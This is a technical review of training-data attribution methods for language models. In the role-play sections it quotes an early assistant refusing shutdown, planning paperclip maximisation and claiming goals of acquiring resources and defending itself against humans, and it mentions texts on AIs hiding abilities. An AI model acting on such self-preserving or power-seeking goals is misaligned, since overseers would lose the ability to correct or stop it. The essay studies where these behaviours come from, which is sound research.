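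The clearest case is the embedding layer, where $A$ is a list of how often each token occurs. If "the" makes up one token in 20 and "shut" one in 20,000, a shared "the" gets a weight of 20 and a shared "shut" a weight of 20,000. Damping reduces the difference, but the correction still has much the same effect as the rarity weights in BM25. Something similar probably happens in the lower internal layers, where the input vectors still mostly reflect the current token.

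A better approximation of the Hessian does not necessarily reduce word overlap, and in one comparison it increased it. Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 passages for the inflation query on their smallest model. Of the top 50 passages, 36 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index" with EK-FAC, but only 10 did with the plain product. The plain product's top passage was a glossary of damage records for used cars. For the shutdown reply, its top passage was a craft tutorial, while EK-FAC's was a talk about Spartan warriors that shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply. Common directions with large gradients had apparently dominated the plain product, and removing them gave shared words more influence on the ranking.

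Curvature correction can also reduce the effect of shared template wording. Chang and colleagues' queries all followed templates such as "is located in the following country", and even with a standard correction, many top passages mainly resembled the template. They then estimated the curvature partly from the queries, which reduced the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,000 directions in their compressed gradients. This shifted weight from the template wording to the names that distinguish one fact from another.

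### How much belongs to the method

The choice of scoring method affects which training examples a list contains. Sindlinger and colleagues scored the same trained models using no curvature correction, TrackStar's correction, and K-FAC. K-FAC was best at finding sentences with the grammatical patterns they tested, TrackStar was best for facts, and the uncorrected score was consistently the weakest. Since the models were the same, these differences must come from the scores.

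Some of the overlap reflects a real effect of training rather than an artefact. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the plain product of the two gradients closely approximates how much training on the passage would change the query's loss. It rewards a shared next token because a training step on that token would raise its probability in similar contexts. The artefacts come from choices researchers make around this calculation, such as leaving out layers, dividing by length or searching only passages that BM25 has selected.

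Some of the effect of word overlap also exists in the model's own representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* showed this with paraphrase tests that did not use gradients. On one of its two datasets, vectors from the last token alone consistently did worse than averages over all tokens. This matters because gradient scores multiply vectors from single positions. The paper traces the effect largely to pretraining, so improving the attribution method would not remove it.

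The errors add information that the representations lack. In one case from *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, the nearest examples by gradient broke a problem into subproblems, as the test example did, while the nearest by internal representation did not. The gradient there seems to have reflected the structure of the answer, not just shared words.

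Splitting a passage's score by token is one way to estimate how much shared words contribute. *dattri-LLM* (2026) gives a formula whose parts add up exactly to the full score, for the plain product as well as for K-FAC and EK-FAC. The parts are hard to interpret because the vector at each position contains information from earlier text, and the update that teaches a word happens at the position before it. For the passage about a man dying of thirst, one of the top results for the shutdown reply, the simple split highlighted words like "he" and "well". When Grosse and colleagues instead removed each token's own contribution to the loss, "monster" and "anything to drink" stood out.

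Scoring the same passages with an untrained copy of the network would be a cleaner control. Its predictions are close to uniform and its embeddings don't yet encode meaning, so any word overlap in its top-scoring passages would come from the scoring formula and the network's design.

Although the formula is the same for every model size, word overlap can fall in larger trained models without more abstract learning, because larger models also predict common phrases better. If a larger model already gives "possible" a very high probability after "as long as", its error there is close to zero, and passages that share the phrase lose their influence. Those passages would then rank lower even if both models had learned the phrase in the same way. Comparing the two models' losses on the shared phrases would show how much of the fall this explains.

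## Scans of pretraining data in models of increasing size

The claim that influence becomes more abstract as models grow comes from Grosse and colleagues. They compared the top-attributed examples in four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic called the increase in abstraction "perhaps the most striking trend" in the results. The examples Grosse and colleagues print support the claim well, but the longer rankings in their appendices are messier. In those rankings, relevance seems to grow with model size more clearly than word overlap shrinks.

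### How the scans worked

For most queries, Grosse and colleagues scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data, using only the multilayer perceptron weights. Computing each passage's gradient takes the most computation. That gradient is the same for every query, so one pass can serve many queries if all the query gradients fit in memory. To make them fit, Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's query gradient, after multiplying it by the inverse Hessian, as a sum of 32 outer products. This approximation barely changed the scores in the largest model.

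Because they shared the work in this way, they didn't need to preselect passages by keyword for most scans. They still ran some keyword-filtered searches, one of which produced one of the best-known examples, the story of the quarrelling body parts. They print this story among the largest model's top results for the shutdown reply, but it was the top result in the filtered data, not in the unfiltered scan.

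Ten million passages are a fraction of the pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues estimated from the shape of the score distribution that, for most queries, about 5 million random passages would contain as many highly influential ones as the ten best results of a keyword-filtered search. The scans were probably large enough to show what kinds of text rank highly, but they must have missed some passages with even higher scores.

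The appendix lists 29 queries. For eight of them, the paper prints passages from the smallest and the largest model side by side.

### What led at each size

For the shutdown reply, all of the smallest model's top 20 passages shared short strings of tokens with it, and "continue existing" and "as long as" appeared throughout the top 100. Besides the passage about Anglican bishops, the top ten included a complaint that stock market colleges want to "continue existing", spam comments about CBD oil, and a report on arsenic in Bangladeshi wells.

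The largest model's top ten are very different. Four involve talking machines: the spaceship's computer, a home assistant that refuses to unlock its owner's front door, a script of canned chatbot answers about emotions, and a comment thread addressed to a visiting machine intelligence. Two are about survival (the man dying of thirst, and aliens deciding whether humanity may live), and one is about consent to donating bone marrow. The other three have no obvious connection to the reply: a dialogue between geometric shapes, a political commentary on jihadism, and a story about a truck dealer's insurance claim.

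Some of these passages still share wording with the reply. The aliens discuss whether to let humans "continue existing", the bone marrow passage contains "do not consent", and the commentary on jihadism contains "dependence on the continuation of", where the reply has "depends on the continuation of". The jihadism commentary seems to share nothing else with the reply. Phrase matches are much less dominant in this list than in the small model's.

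In the trade query, a user asks whether the assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness modules should exchange favours, and the assistant warns that this "encourages a race to the bottom". The passage printed for the smallest model contains that last phrase, "a race to the bottom", but is about parody and misinformation. The largest model's top passage explains how to design objectives for AI systems, using the example of a cleaning robot that damages the floor while trying a new method. It has the same subject as the reply but doesn't describe the proposed trade or anything like it.

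The parody query gives stronger evidence, partly because the comparison covers 50 passages instead of one. In the query, a user claims to have a condition that requires false answers and asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber, who has supposedly made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". In the smallest model, all of the top 50 passages contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". In the largest model, the top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The published example imagines the townships of a Scottish island putting up border walls after Brexit and making their own trade deals with the USA and North Korea. Satire about Scottish townships shares very little vocabulary with satire about Canada.

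The arithmetic problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold to her friends over two months. The small model's passage came from a lawsuit about elevator clips, while the passage printed for the large model works through the sums behind the friendship paradox (on average, people's friends have more friends than they do). But the problem includes the phrase "to 48 of her friends", and the large model's passage repeats "friends" constantly, so this example can't show whether the match comes from shared procedure or shared words. The passage ranked just above it, a transcript of someone solving trigonometry problems, is better evidence of shared procedure because it shares the step-by-step calculation but not the story.

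Grosse and colleagues tested code without helpful names by taking a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, and renaming its variables A, B, C and so on. The passage they printed for the small model repeated the tokens A, B and C. For the large model, they printed a binary search in Java, a different programming language, with ordinary names such as "left" and "right". It shares some symbols and keywords with the renamed program, but the main similarity is the algorithm. However, the Java passage ranked only third after filtering, and the two passages above it were other kinds of code.

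### Facts and famous quotations

Word overlap remains high at every size when the query is a simple fact. For "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the passages shown for both the smallest and the largest model state the fact in nearly the same words. Grosse and colleagues report that, for all four models, the top 100 passages for simple facts often contained the information needed for the answer.

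The same pattern was stronger for famous quotations. For six passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, all of the top 100 results in every model contained near-identical text. Grosse and colleagues used these queries to check that their method could detect copying. They then looked for copying in the assistant's ordinary replies. They found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph with the same sequence of ideas, even in keyword-filtered data, where copies should be easiest to find.

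However, the score doesn't measure how much a model depends on a text. In the largest model, the top passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the one for the *Anna Karenina* sentence scored only 0.009, likely because the model already gives Tolstoy's sentence a very high probability that one more copy would hardly change.

When a query asks for exact words, as with a fact or a quotation, text containing those words is the most useful training data for a model of any size. We should therefore expect word overlap to disappear with scale only where text with different wording can also teach the answer.

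### Role-play

The evidence about traits comes from three replies in which an early version of the assistant behaved like a misaligned AI: the refusal to be shut down, the paperclip plan, and an answer about its goals. In the last, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans and "other hostile agents".

For the paperclip plan, the smallest model's top passage was almost entirely the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Its top five also included instructions for configuring a server, an explanation of BM25 and a request for dating advice. The largest model's top five included a review of a game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, a warning that an AI might hide its abilities until it could protect itself, and an explanation of why almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power. Two of the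 five mention paperclips, so they share a rare word with the query as well as its theme.

For the reply about goals, the smallest model's printed passage was a page about Minecraft servers. The aim of one game it describes is to "gather resources, survive and defend yourself" against hostile players. Grosse and colleagues treat this as a phrase match, but the passage also describes an agent that collects resources and fights off enemies, which is what the assistant said it would do. A reader could reasonably call this abstract influence in the smallest model. The largest model's passage was the essay about the robot that disables its off switch so it can fetch coffee.

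Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play comes from imitating both characters in the training data and explicit descriptions of how such characters behave. They add that the imitation is highly abstract, because they never found near-identical sentences in the training data. This fits the character account better than the phrase account. Non-fiction also seems to matter, since the largest model's top passages for the paperclip and goals replies were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of AI.

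Their case against planning is weaker. It rests on the lack of influential passages about complex plans and on the argument that imitation already explains the results. But imitation and planning are hard to separate using these passages. The coffee essay describes a robot that protects itself, and explains that it does so because it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off. A model could learn the behaviour, the reasoning, or both from this essay, and the influence score would be high in each case.

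### The longer rankings

The crowdworkers' summaries are more complete than the printed pairs. They describe the top six passages for each of seven queries in the 810-million, 6.4-billion and 52-billion-parameter models, including passages that the filter for highly concentrated influence removed elsewhere. The following counts, each out of six, are based on these descriptions.

| Query | What counts as a match | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
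|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Contains program code | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Babysitter's pay | Contains a calculation or maths problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Trade between modules | Discusses AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bullet without gravity | Discusses physics | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Who took the Ring to Mount Doom | Discusses *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| First US president | Mentions George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
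| Measuring inflation | Names the Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The counts are small and depend on brief descriptions, so each row is weak evidence on its own. The top three rows support the trend, but in the next two the smallest model did as well as the largest and better than the middle-sized one. For the bullet question, the smallest model's top passage contained the user's question word for word and also discussed the physics. The first-president query contradicts the trend. The largest model's top passage was about *Doctor Who*, and the only connection the crowdworker found was that it mentioned "the first" of something.

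The inflation row is the most informative about word overlap. All six of the largest model's passages mention the Consumer Price Index, compared with one of the smallest model's. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list included NASA reports about lava flows that inflate. For this query, the largest model's passages share more words with the correct answer than the smaller models' passages do, because the relevant text uses those words.

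This suggests an alternative to the view that small models learn from phrases and large ones from meaning. Larger models' top passages may be relevant more often, with word overlap falling only when the relevant text is worded differently from the query. Small models' rankings would then contain more irrelevant text, some of which shares phrases with the query.

Some evidence suggests that part of the irrelevant text is error. For the question about a babysitter's pay, the smallest model's top passage was about German politics and had a score of 9.924. Taken literally, that score means one extra copy of the passage would make the answer about 20,000 times more probable. The next five passages were computer code, and the crowdworkers found no connection to the question except perhaps the dollar signs. Passages like these support neither the phrase account nor the character account.

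### How the examples were chosen

Grosse and colleagues say that some of the passages they print are not the top-ranked ones. For the largest model, they print the second-ranked passage for the clips problem, the third for binary search and the fourth for the paperclip plan. This matters little for clips and paperclips, because the higher-ranked passages were also relevant. It matters more for binary search, because the top two passages were a Python program with if-else statements and a sorting algorithm. Someone who saw only the printed Java program would wrongly think that the model's strongest influence came from the same algorithm.

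The filter for concentrated influence also affects the comparison, and not always in the expected direction. For inflation, the smallest model's printed passage scored 0.122, but the crowdworkers' list for that model includes six passages that scored between 0.151 and 0.190. The filter presumably removed all six. Only one of them seems to name the Consumer Price Index, whereas the printed passage states the fact outright, so here the filter made the small model's results look more sensible than its raw ranking would. The selection therefore can't explain the whole trend, but it makes individual pairs a poor guide to the trend's strength.

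A bigger weakness is that Grosse and colleagues never measured word overlap at different model sizes. Their one published keyword count compares two scoring methods in the smallest model, and they based their statements about size on reading the lists. They also had no comparison group of passages that share as many words with the query but have a different theme. Once the scans exist, BM25 scores for the top 100 passages at each size would take little extra compute. These scores would show whether overlap falls as models grow, for which queries, and whether overlap in the two intermediate models lies between that in the smallest and largest.

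### Smaller scores in larger models

Scores were also much lower in the largest model. The table compares the passages that Grosse and colleagues printed.

| Query | 810 million | 52 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2 |
| Superintelligent goals | 0.229 | 0.088 | 3 |
| Clips problem | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5 |
| Trade between modules | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 10 |
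| Paperclip plan | 0.910 | 0.075 | 12 |
| Parody | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |

Grosse and colleagues used a slightly coarser approximation of the curvature for the largest model, splitting each layer's matrices into two blocks to save memory. The same split changed the smallest model's scores only a little, so it probably doesn't explain differences this large.

The lower scores allow a more modest explanation of the trend. In the trade query, the passage about the cleaning robot ranked first in the largest model with a score of 0.126, while the sixth-ranked passage in the smallest model scored 0.488. If the cleaning-robot passage had the same influence in both models, it would top one list and be far down the other. Phrase matches and errors could have hidden abstract influence already present in the small model. Once a larger model predicted the common phrases well, the thematic passages would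 move to the top without becoming more influential.

Scoring the same passages in all four models would show whether this happened. If the cleaning-robot passage scored near zero in the smallest model, that would mean abstract influence grew, while a score of 0.1 or more would mean the change was mostly a loss of phrase matches. Grosse and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their test with translated queries comes closer, but it used each model's own top ten passages instead of a common set.

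If abstract influence grows with model size, we can't use a small model to find out where a large model's traits, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown, came from. If that influence is only easier to see in large models, experiments on small ones could still find it by removing the phrase matches first.

### Two readings of one study

Sindlinger and colleagues cite the scans for seemingly opposite conclusions. They write in their review of earlier work that Grosse and colleagues found influence to be driven by "surface-level features rather than semantic content", but when discussing limitations they cite the same study as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structures in larger models.

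The first reading fits the results for the smallest model, for factual queries and quotations, and for the top and bottom layers, as well as the sensitivity to word order. The second fits the comparison between the smallest and largest models on role-play, parody and code. The first reading is wrong as a summary of the whole study, because the paper's main example is a passage that shares a theme with the reply but few of its words. It may still be a reasonable expectation for Sindlinger and colleagues' models, which are smaller than the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied.

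Their experiments also give a partial result on scale. With more training text, the top ten for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" contained fewer sentences with the same reflexive construction and more with related constructions, such as "the boy hurt his knee". This resembles growing abstraction, but the result is mainly about data, because the training text increased from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens while model size changed only once. The model trained on the least text chose the right pronoun only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did slightly better when the reflexive sentences were missing from its training data. Its top ten may therefore be sentences that resemble the query rather than sentences that taught the model the rule.

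### Evidence from open models

Studies of openly available models offer some support for the trend, but they test it less directly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training text behind individual model components called induction heads, instead of the text behind a model's replies. Induction heads are parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict B when A appears again. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top training samples often looked more abstract than in a Pythia model with 14 million. They included repeated phrase templates, tables of months and values, and fragments of web page code, in which the structure repeats even where the exact tokens differ.

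This is the direction one would expect from Grosse and colleagues' results. But it is again a judgement from reading examples, and Pythia and OLMo-2 differ in training data and design as well as size. A component that detects repetition could also become more flexible without the influences on a whole reply changing in the same way.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study grammar in a model with 67 million parameters. It suggests that its method may remain valid at larger scale, because *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. It also cites Grosse and colleagues and expects that the wording and structure of the influential sentences might change in a larger model.

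These expectations are compatible. The top 20 passages in a scan of 10 million are one in every 500,000, so they barely affect how well two models agree over the whole dataset. A small and a large model could respond similarly to most training data and still have completely different top passages. A correlation across the dataset therefore can't replace a direct comparison of the rankings.

The Pythia models would be well suited to a comparison across model sizes because they range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and most were trained on the same text in the same order. A study could run the same queries on each model, score one fixed set of passages, and measure the word overlap between each query and its most influential passages. This would separate the effect of size from differences in data. It would also show whether passages that share a query's theme gain influence as models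 grow, or passages that share its phrases lose it.

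## Fact-tracing benchmarks against word search

Nobody knows the true source of an assistant's reply about being shut down, so a list of top-attributed examples for it can't be checked. Facts are easier to check. If a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", we can look for the training passages that state or imply this, called entailing examples. Fact tracing scores an attribution method by how high it ranks them. BM25 usually scores higher on this test than influence methods do. The details of the benchmarks mostly suggest that influence scores are still better than counting shared words, although BM25's results look like strong evidence against this.

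### The first benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They tested it on facts it had got wrong before fine-tuning and got right afterwards, and counted the sentences expressing those facts as the correct sources.

Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first entailing example for each fact, averaged over all facts. If a method's first entailing examples for three facts have ranks 1, 4 and 10, the reciprocals are 1, 0.25 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.45. The score depends mostly on the very top of each list. Moving the second fact's example from rank 4 to rank 1 would add 0.25 to the mean, while moving the third's from rank 10 to rank 5 would add only 0.03.

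BM25 scored 0.78. The best model-based method, which combined gradient products with the similarity of the model's internal representations, scored 0.68. Scoring every sentence would have taken too much compute, so Akyürek and colleagues gave each method a short list for each fact, with all the correct sentences and a few hundred others. A shorter list can only help the model-based methods, since it removes incorrect sentences that might outrank the correct ones, so it can't explain why they scored below BM25.

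The result reversed on invented facts, where the gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Each entity had four written forms, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and the relations were reworded too. This win is less reliable than the earlier loss, because the short list again helped the gradient method. Chang and colleagues later found that TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentences from about 300 others, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million.

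### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web pages with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they scored every passage, without sampling or BM25 preselection.

TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, compresses the result to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's. Even compressed, the vectors for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

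An entailment classifier labeled web passages by whether they stated a given fact. In a manual check, 13 percent of the passages it accepted and 11 percent of those it rejected were misclassified. Most labels for a second, smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences came from the dataset's own annotations.

Chang and colleagues also introduced the tail-patch test, which measures a passage's effect on the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, using the pretraining settings, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact and then over all facts.

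| Method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| Also without scaling to length 1 | – | – | 0.003 | +0.04% |

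Gecko is a search model that compares texts by meaning, through vectors from a separate neural network. Like BM25, it doesn't use the model under study.

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. On Wikipedia, TrackStar's choices had more effect than even the sentences known to state the fact. This was still true when only the top sentence for each fact was used (+1.90 percent for TrackStar, +0.89 percent for the known sentences), so the difference isn't due to TrackStar having more sentences to choose from further down the list.

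The ablations (tests with parts of the method removed) show that the two measures can also improve separately. On Wikipedia, scaling gradients to length 1 raised the reciprocal rank of an otherwise uncorrected gradient product from 0.064 to 0.266 and its tail-patch score from 0.35 to 0.65 percent. The query-based curvature correction, which gives less weight to the wording of the question template, raised the reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 but the tail-patch score only from 0.87 to 0.90 percent, so TrackStar became better at finding statements of the fact while the examples it chose became only slightly more influential.

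### What the tail-patch test can show

The test favours gradient methods by design, because it measures the effect of one small training step, which a product of gradients approximates. BM25 was not designed to predict this effect. Gradient methods can still fail the test, as the bottom row of the table shows.

There is some evidence that the tail-patch test agrees with tests that need more compute. *LoRIF* (2026) compared tail-patch scores with a measure of how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on different subsets of the data. Methods that did well on one also did well on the other, except for a method based on similar internal representations. *LoRIF* took one training step on all the top passages together rather than one on each. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does the same and reports the change in log-probability. Because of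 such differences in procedure and reporting, tail-patch scores from different papers usually can't be compared.

A bigger limitation is that the extra step happens after the model has learned most of what it will learn. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early in pretraining, another step on that sentence may change little, so the true source gets a low score.

Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this explains part of the gap. For facts the model already completed correctly, TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.69 percent and the true fact sentences raised it by 0.32 percent, a ratio of about 2.2. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.42 and 1.10 percent, a ratio of 1.3. When the model hasn't learned a fact, a plain statement of it is almost as effective as the passages TrackStar selects. So the tail-patch results don't show that the model originally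 learned its facts from passages that don't state them.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Many of TrackStar's top passages for C4 fall into a few recognisable types:

- **Partial name matches.** For "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa", the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopian human rights. The second was a one-line comment on a song whose title contained "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu".
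- **Frequent answers.** Some passages only make a common answer more likely, such as "English" for any question about a language.
- **Relation templates.** For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- **Multi-step support.** For a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam and had ancestors from the Netherlands.
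- **Noise.** For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics.

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact and another 40 percent at least partly matched one of the names. Across all facts, 62 percent of the top passages at least partly matched the answer.

It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because it includes the passages that state the fact, and a partial match needs only one word of the name. "United Airlines" might count as a match for "United States". Chang and colleagues' passages can also be up to 2,048 tokens long, so it would help to know how often a random passage of the same length matches the answer.

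These matches may be more than superficial. Chang and colleagues suggest that many of the passages teach the model base rates, meaning how likely an answer is without any information about the particular subject. If most people called Alemayehu in the training data have some connection to Ethiopia, then Addis Ababa is a sensible guess for where one of them died. A passage about another Alemayehu strengthens that guess. It shares a word with the query, but to use it the model has to generalise from one person to another rather than copy a familiar phrase.

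Varying the subject in the tail-patch test would help distinguish the possibilities. If one training step on the professor's biography makes "Addis Ababa" more likely for every name, the passage mainly makes the model give that answer more often in general. If it does so only for Ethiopian names, the model is using an association between names and places. If it does so only for people called Alemayehu, the shared word causes most of the effect.

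Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model trained on Wikipedia. They used only facts that the model failed to learn when they removed the supporting sentences before training. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66 percent named only one of its two entities and 19 percent named both. They point out that sentences naming only one entity are far more common, which fits the base-rate explanation.

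Because of the same imbalance, 19 percent is a stronger result than it seems. Suppose 100 sentences name both Paris and France and 100,000 name just one of them. If a ranking only checked whether a sentence contained either name, about one top-ten list in a hundred would include a sentence with both. At 19 percent, about two sentences in every list name both, which is a strong preference for sentences about the fact, even though most of the list is still about something else. Some single mentions may also rank highly because the scoring method is biased towards short fragments.

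### Larger models rank entailing examples higher

TrackStar's reciprocal rank rose with model size, from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. The passages that influenced better models more often stated the fact being traced.

This fits the alternative reading of the scans by Grosse and colleagues, in which larger models' top passages become more relevant, whether or not they share fewer words with the query. It seems at first to contradict their claim that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, because passages that state a fact usually share its words.

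The trend is also probably not just a side effect of larger models knowing more. Another statement of a fact should influence a model less if the model already knows the fact well, so entailing examples should rank lower. Chang and colleagues found a hint of this, as reciprocal ranks were slightly lower for facts the 8-billion-parameter model completed correctly (0.358) than for those it got wrong (0.379). Entailing examples still ranked higher for larger models.

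However, we can't tell how much of the rise reflects a change in what the models learned from and how much reflects cleaner gradients. Chang and colleagues didn't measure word overlap at each size, so the link to shared words is an inference from the type of task.

### Does BM25's win make influence superficial?

The argument is roughly that if influence scores tracked meaning, they would find the passages that state a fact. A method that only matches words finds those passages better, so on this argument influence scores must be tracking something shallower.

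An influence score that only counted shared words, but did it well, would perform about as well as BM25. TrackStar performs much worse, so its ranking must differ from BM25's. The difference could come from abstract influence, noise or a different kind of word matching, and the benchmark result alone isn't enough to determine which.

Gecko's results also fit the argument poorly. Gecko, which compares meanings, did about as well as BM25, slightly better on Wikipedia and slightly worse on C4. The comparison is therefore more between searching for a statement and estimating an effect on the model than between words and meaning. If anything, the evidence for shared words is in the other column, where BM25's passages affected the model more than Gecko's in both collections.

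The task itself also gives BM25 an advantage. A sentence that states a fact usually names both entities, and the labels partly depend on this. Chang and colleagues accepted any sentence that contained a form of both names if it came from a Wikipedia abstract known to state the fact, and they acknowledge that this slightly favours word matching. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method when Sindlinger and colleagues used a comparison in which the subject's name could not help. They ranked sentences by how much more each one supported "Paris is in France" than "Paris is in Germany", so "Paris" cancelled out and BM25 had only the countries to match.

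### Benchmarks with less overlap

Several newer benchmarks try to remove this advantage. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier benchmarks because BM25 could exploit the shared names. They replaced an entity in the supporting passages with a related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the passages taught a consistent false fact and shared fewer words with the question. The table gives the share of supporting passages that each method placed in its top 50.

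| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similar internal representations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient product, scaled to length 1 | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

Jiao and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines. On the largest model, BM25 beat the unscaled gradient product, and comparing internal representations did as well as the best gradient method in the table. But BM25's lead clearly depended on the shared names.

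Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made word matching harder in another way. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with paraphrases and "anti-documents" that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. Across ordinary and disguised questions, the best of eleven text-search methods put a correct source in the top ten 37 percent of the time, and a ranker trained for the task did so 52 percent of the time. The results show that text search can fail when wording is a poor guide, but not that influence functions would do better, because the study didn't test any.

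In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same invented token. Because the function names are unique, the word-search method BM25 found nearly all the relevant documents. EK-FAC, a gradient method, found 59 percent on average, and most other gradient methods found far fewer.

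Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the usual gradient equals the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplied by $1-p$. For a token with probability 0.99, that factor is 0.01, so once the model has learned the words that state the fact, they contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. EK-FAC and the plain gradient product then found essentially all the documents.

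The gradients already contained the information needed to find the source, so at least part of BM25's lead in this benchmark comes from how the standard score combines them. The change of loss also helped on Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia benchmark, where removing the selected passages and retraining reduced the model's accuracy more than with the original loss. But in a second task about sorting objects by invented rules, the two changes raised EK-FAC's share only from 19 to 55 percent, while BM25 still found everything.

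Chang and colleagues had also tried the log-odds and found almost no difference, but they multiplied the factor back in for each token, which gives the ordinary gradient again. Someone looking for where the model learned the fact has good reason to remove the factor, but someone who wants to know what another copy of a passage would do to the finished model should keep it.

Yu and colleagues' distractors raise the same issue. These lines copied the wording of the test question and ended in the correct answer, but named a different function. With them in the training data, EK-FAC's share fell to 6 percent. Yu and colleagues treat the distractors as irrelevant, which is right for someone looking for the source of the fact. But learning that "The output of" one function "is" a certain token could easily make the model more likely to produce that token after a similar question. Some of EK-FAC's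 apparent error may be real influence through wording and base rates.

### From facts to behaviour

Traits have no equivalent of the sentence that states where Carleton College is, so researchers can't test a trait's top passages in quite the same way. The nearest test in *DATE-LM* involves unsafe behaviour. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested whether attribution methods could find them. They then repeated the test after adding safe answers to toxic prompts, including refusals. These answers resemble the unsafe examples in style but show the opposite behaviour.

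On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.33 for EK-FAC and from 0.69 to 0.51 for the scaled gradient product. For WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had ranked many of the safe answers as if they were unsafe. The top-attributed examples for a hostile reply could therefore include many texts in which someone turns down a hostile request, and their shared theme would be weak evidence of which ones made the model hostile.

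## Scans for reasoning questions

Calculations are useful for testing attribution because we can change the numbers and keep the method. If a model answers questions about the slope of a line by recalling solved problems, two questions with different numbers should depend on different documents, whereas if it has learned the method, the same documents should support both answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that the models rely on procedural knowledge from documents that show how to solve a kind of problem. They give fairly strong evidence that the particular numbers hardly matter, but much weaker evidence that the wording hardly matters.

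### The documents and the questions

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. They drew six documents from every batch the models saw in pretraining, with no keyword filter, so the sample should resemble the full data. Like Grosse and colleagues, they used EK-FAC on the multilayer perceptron layers only, and scored pretraining data for answers from fine-tuned models.

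Each model answered 100 questions:

- **Factual (40).** One asks for the name and height of the tallest mountain. Each model got half of these right.
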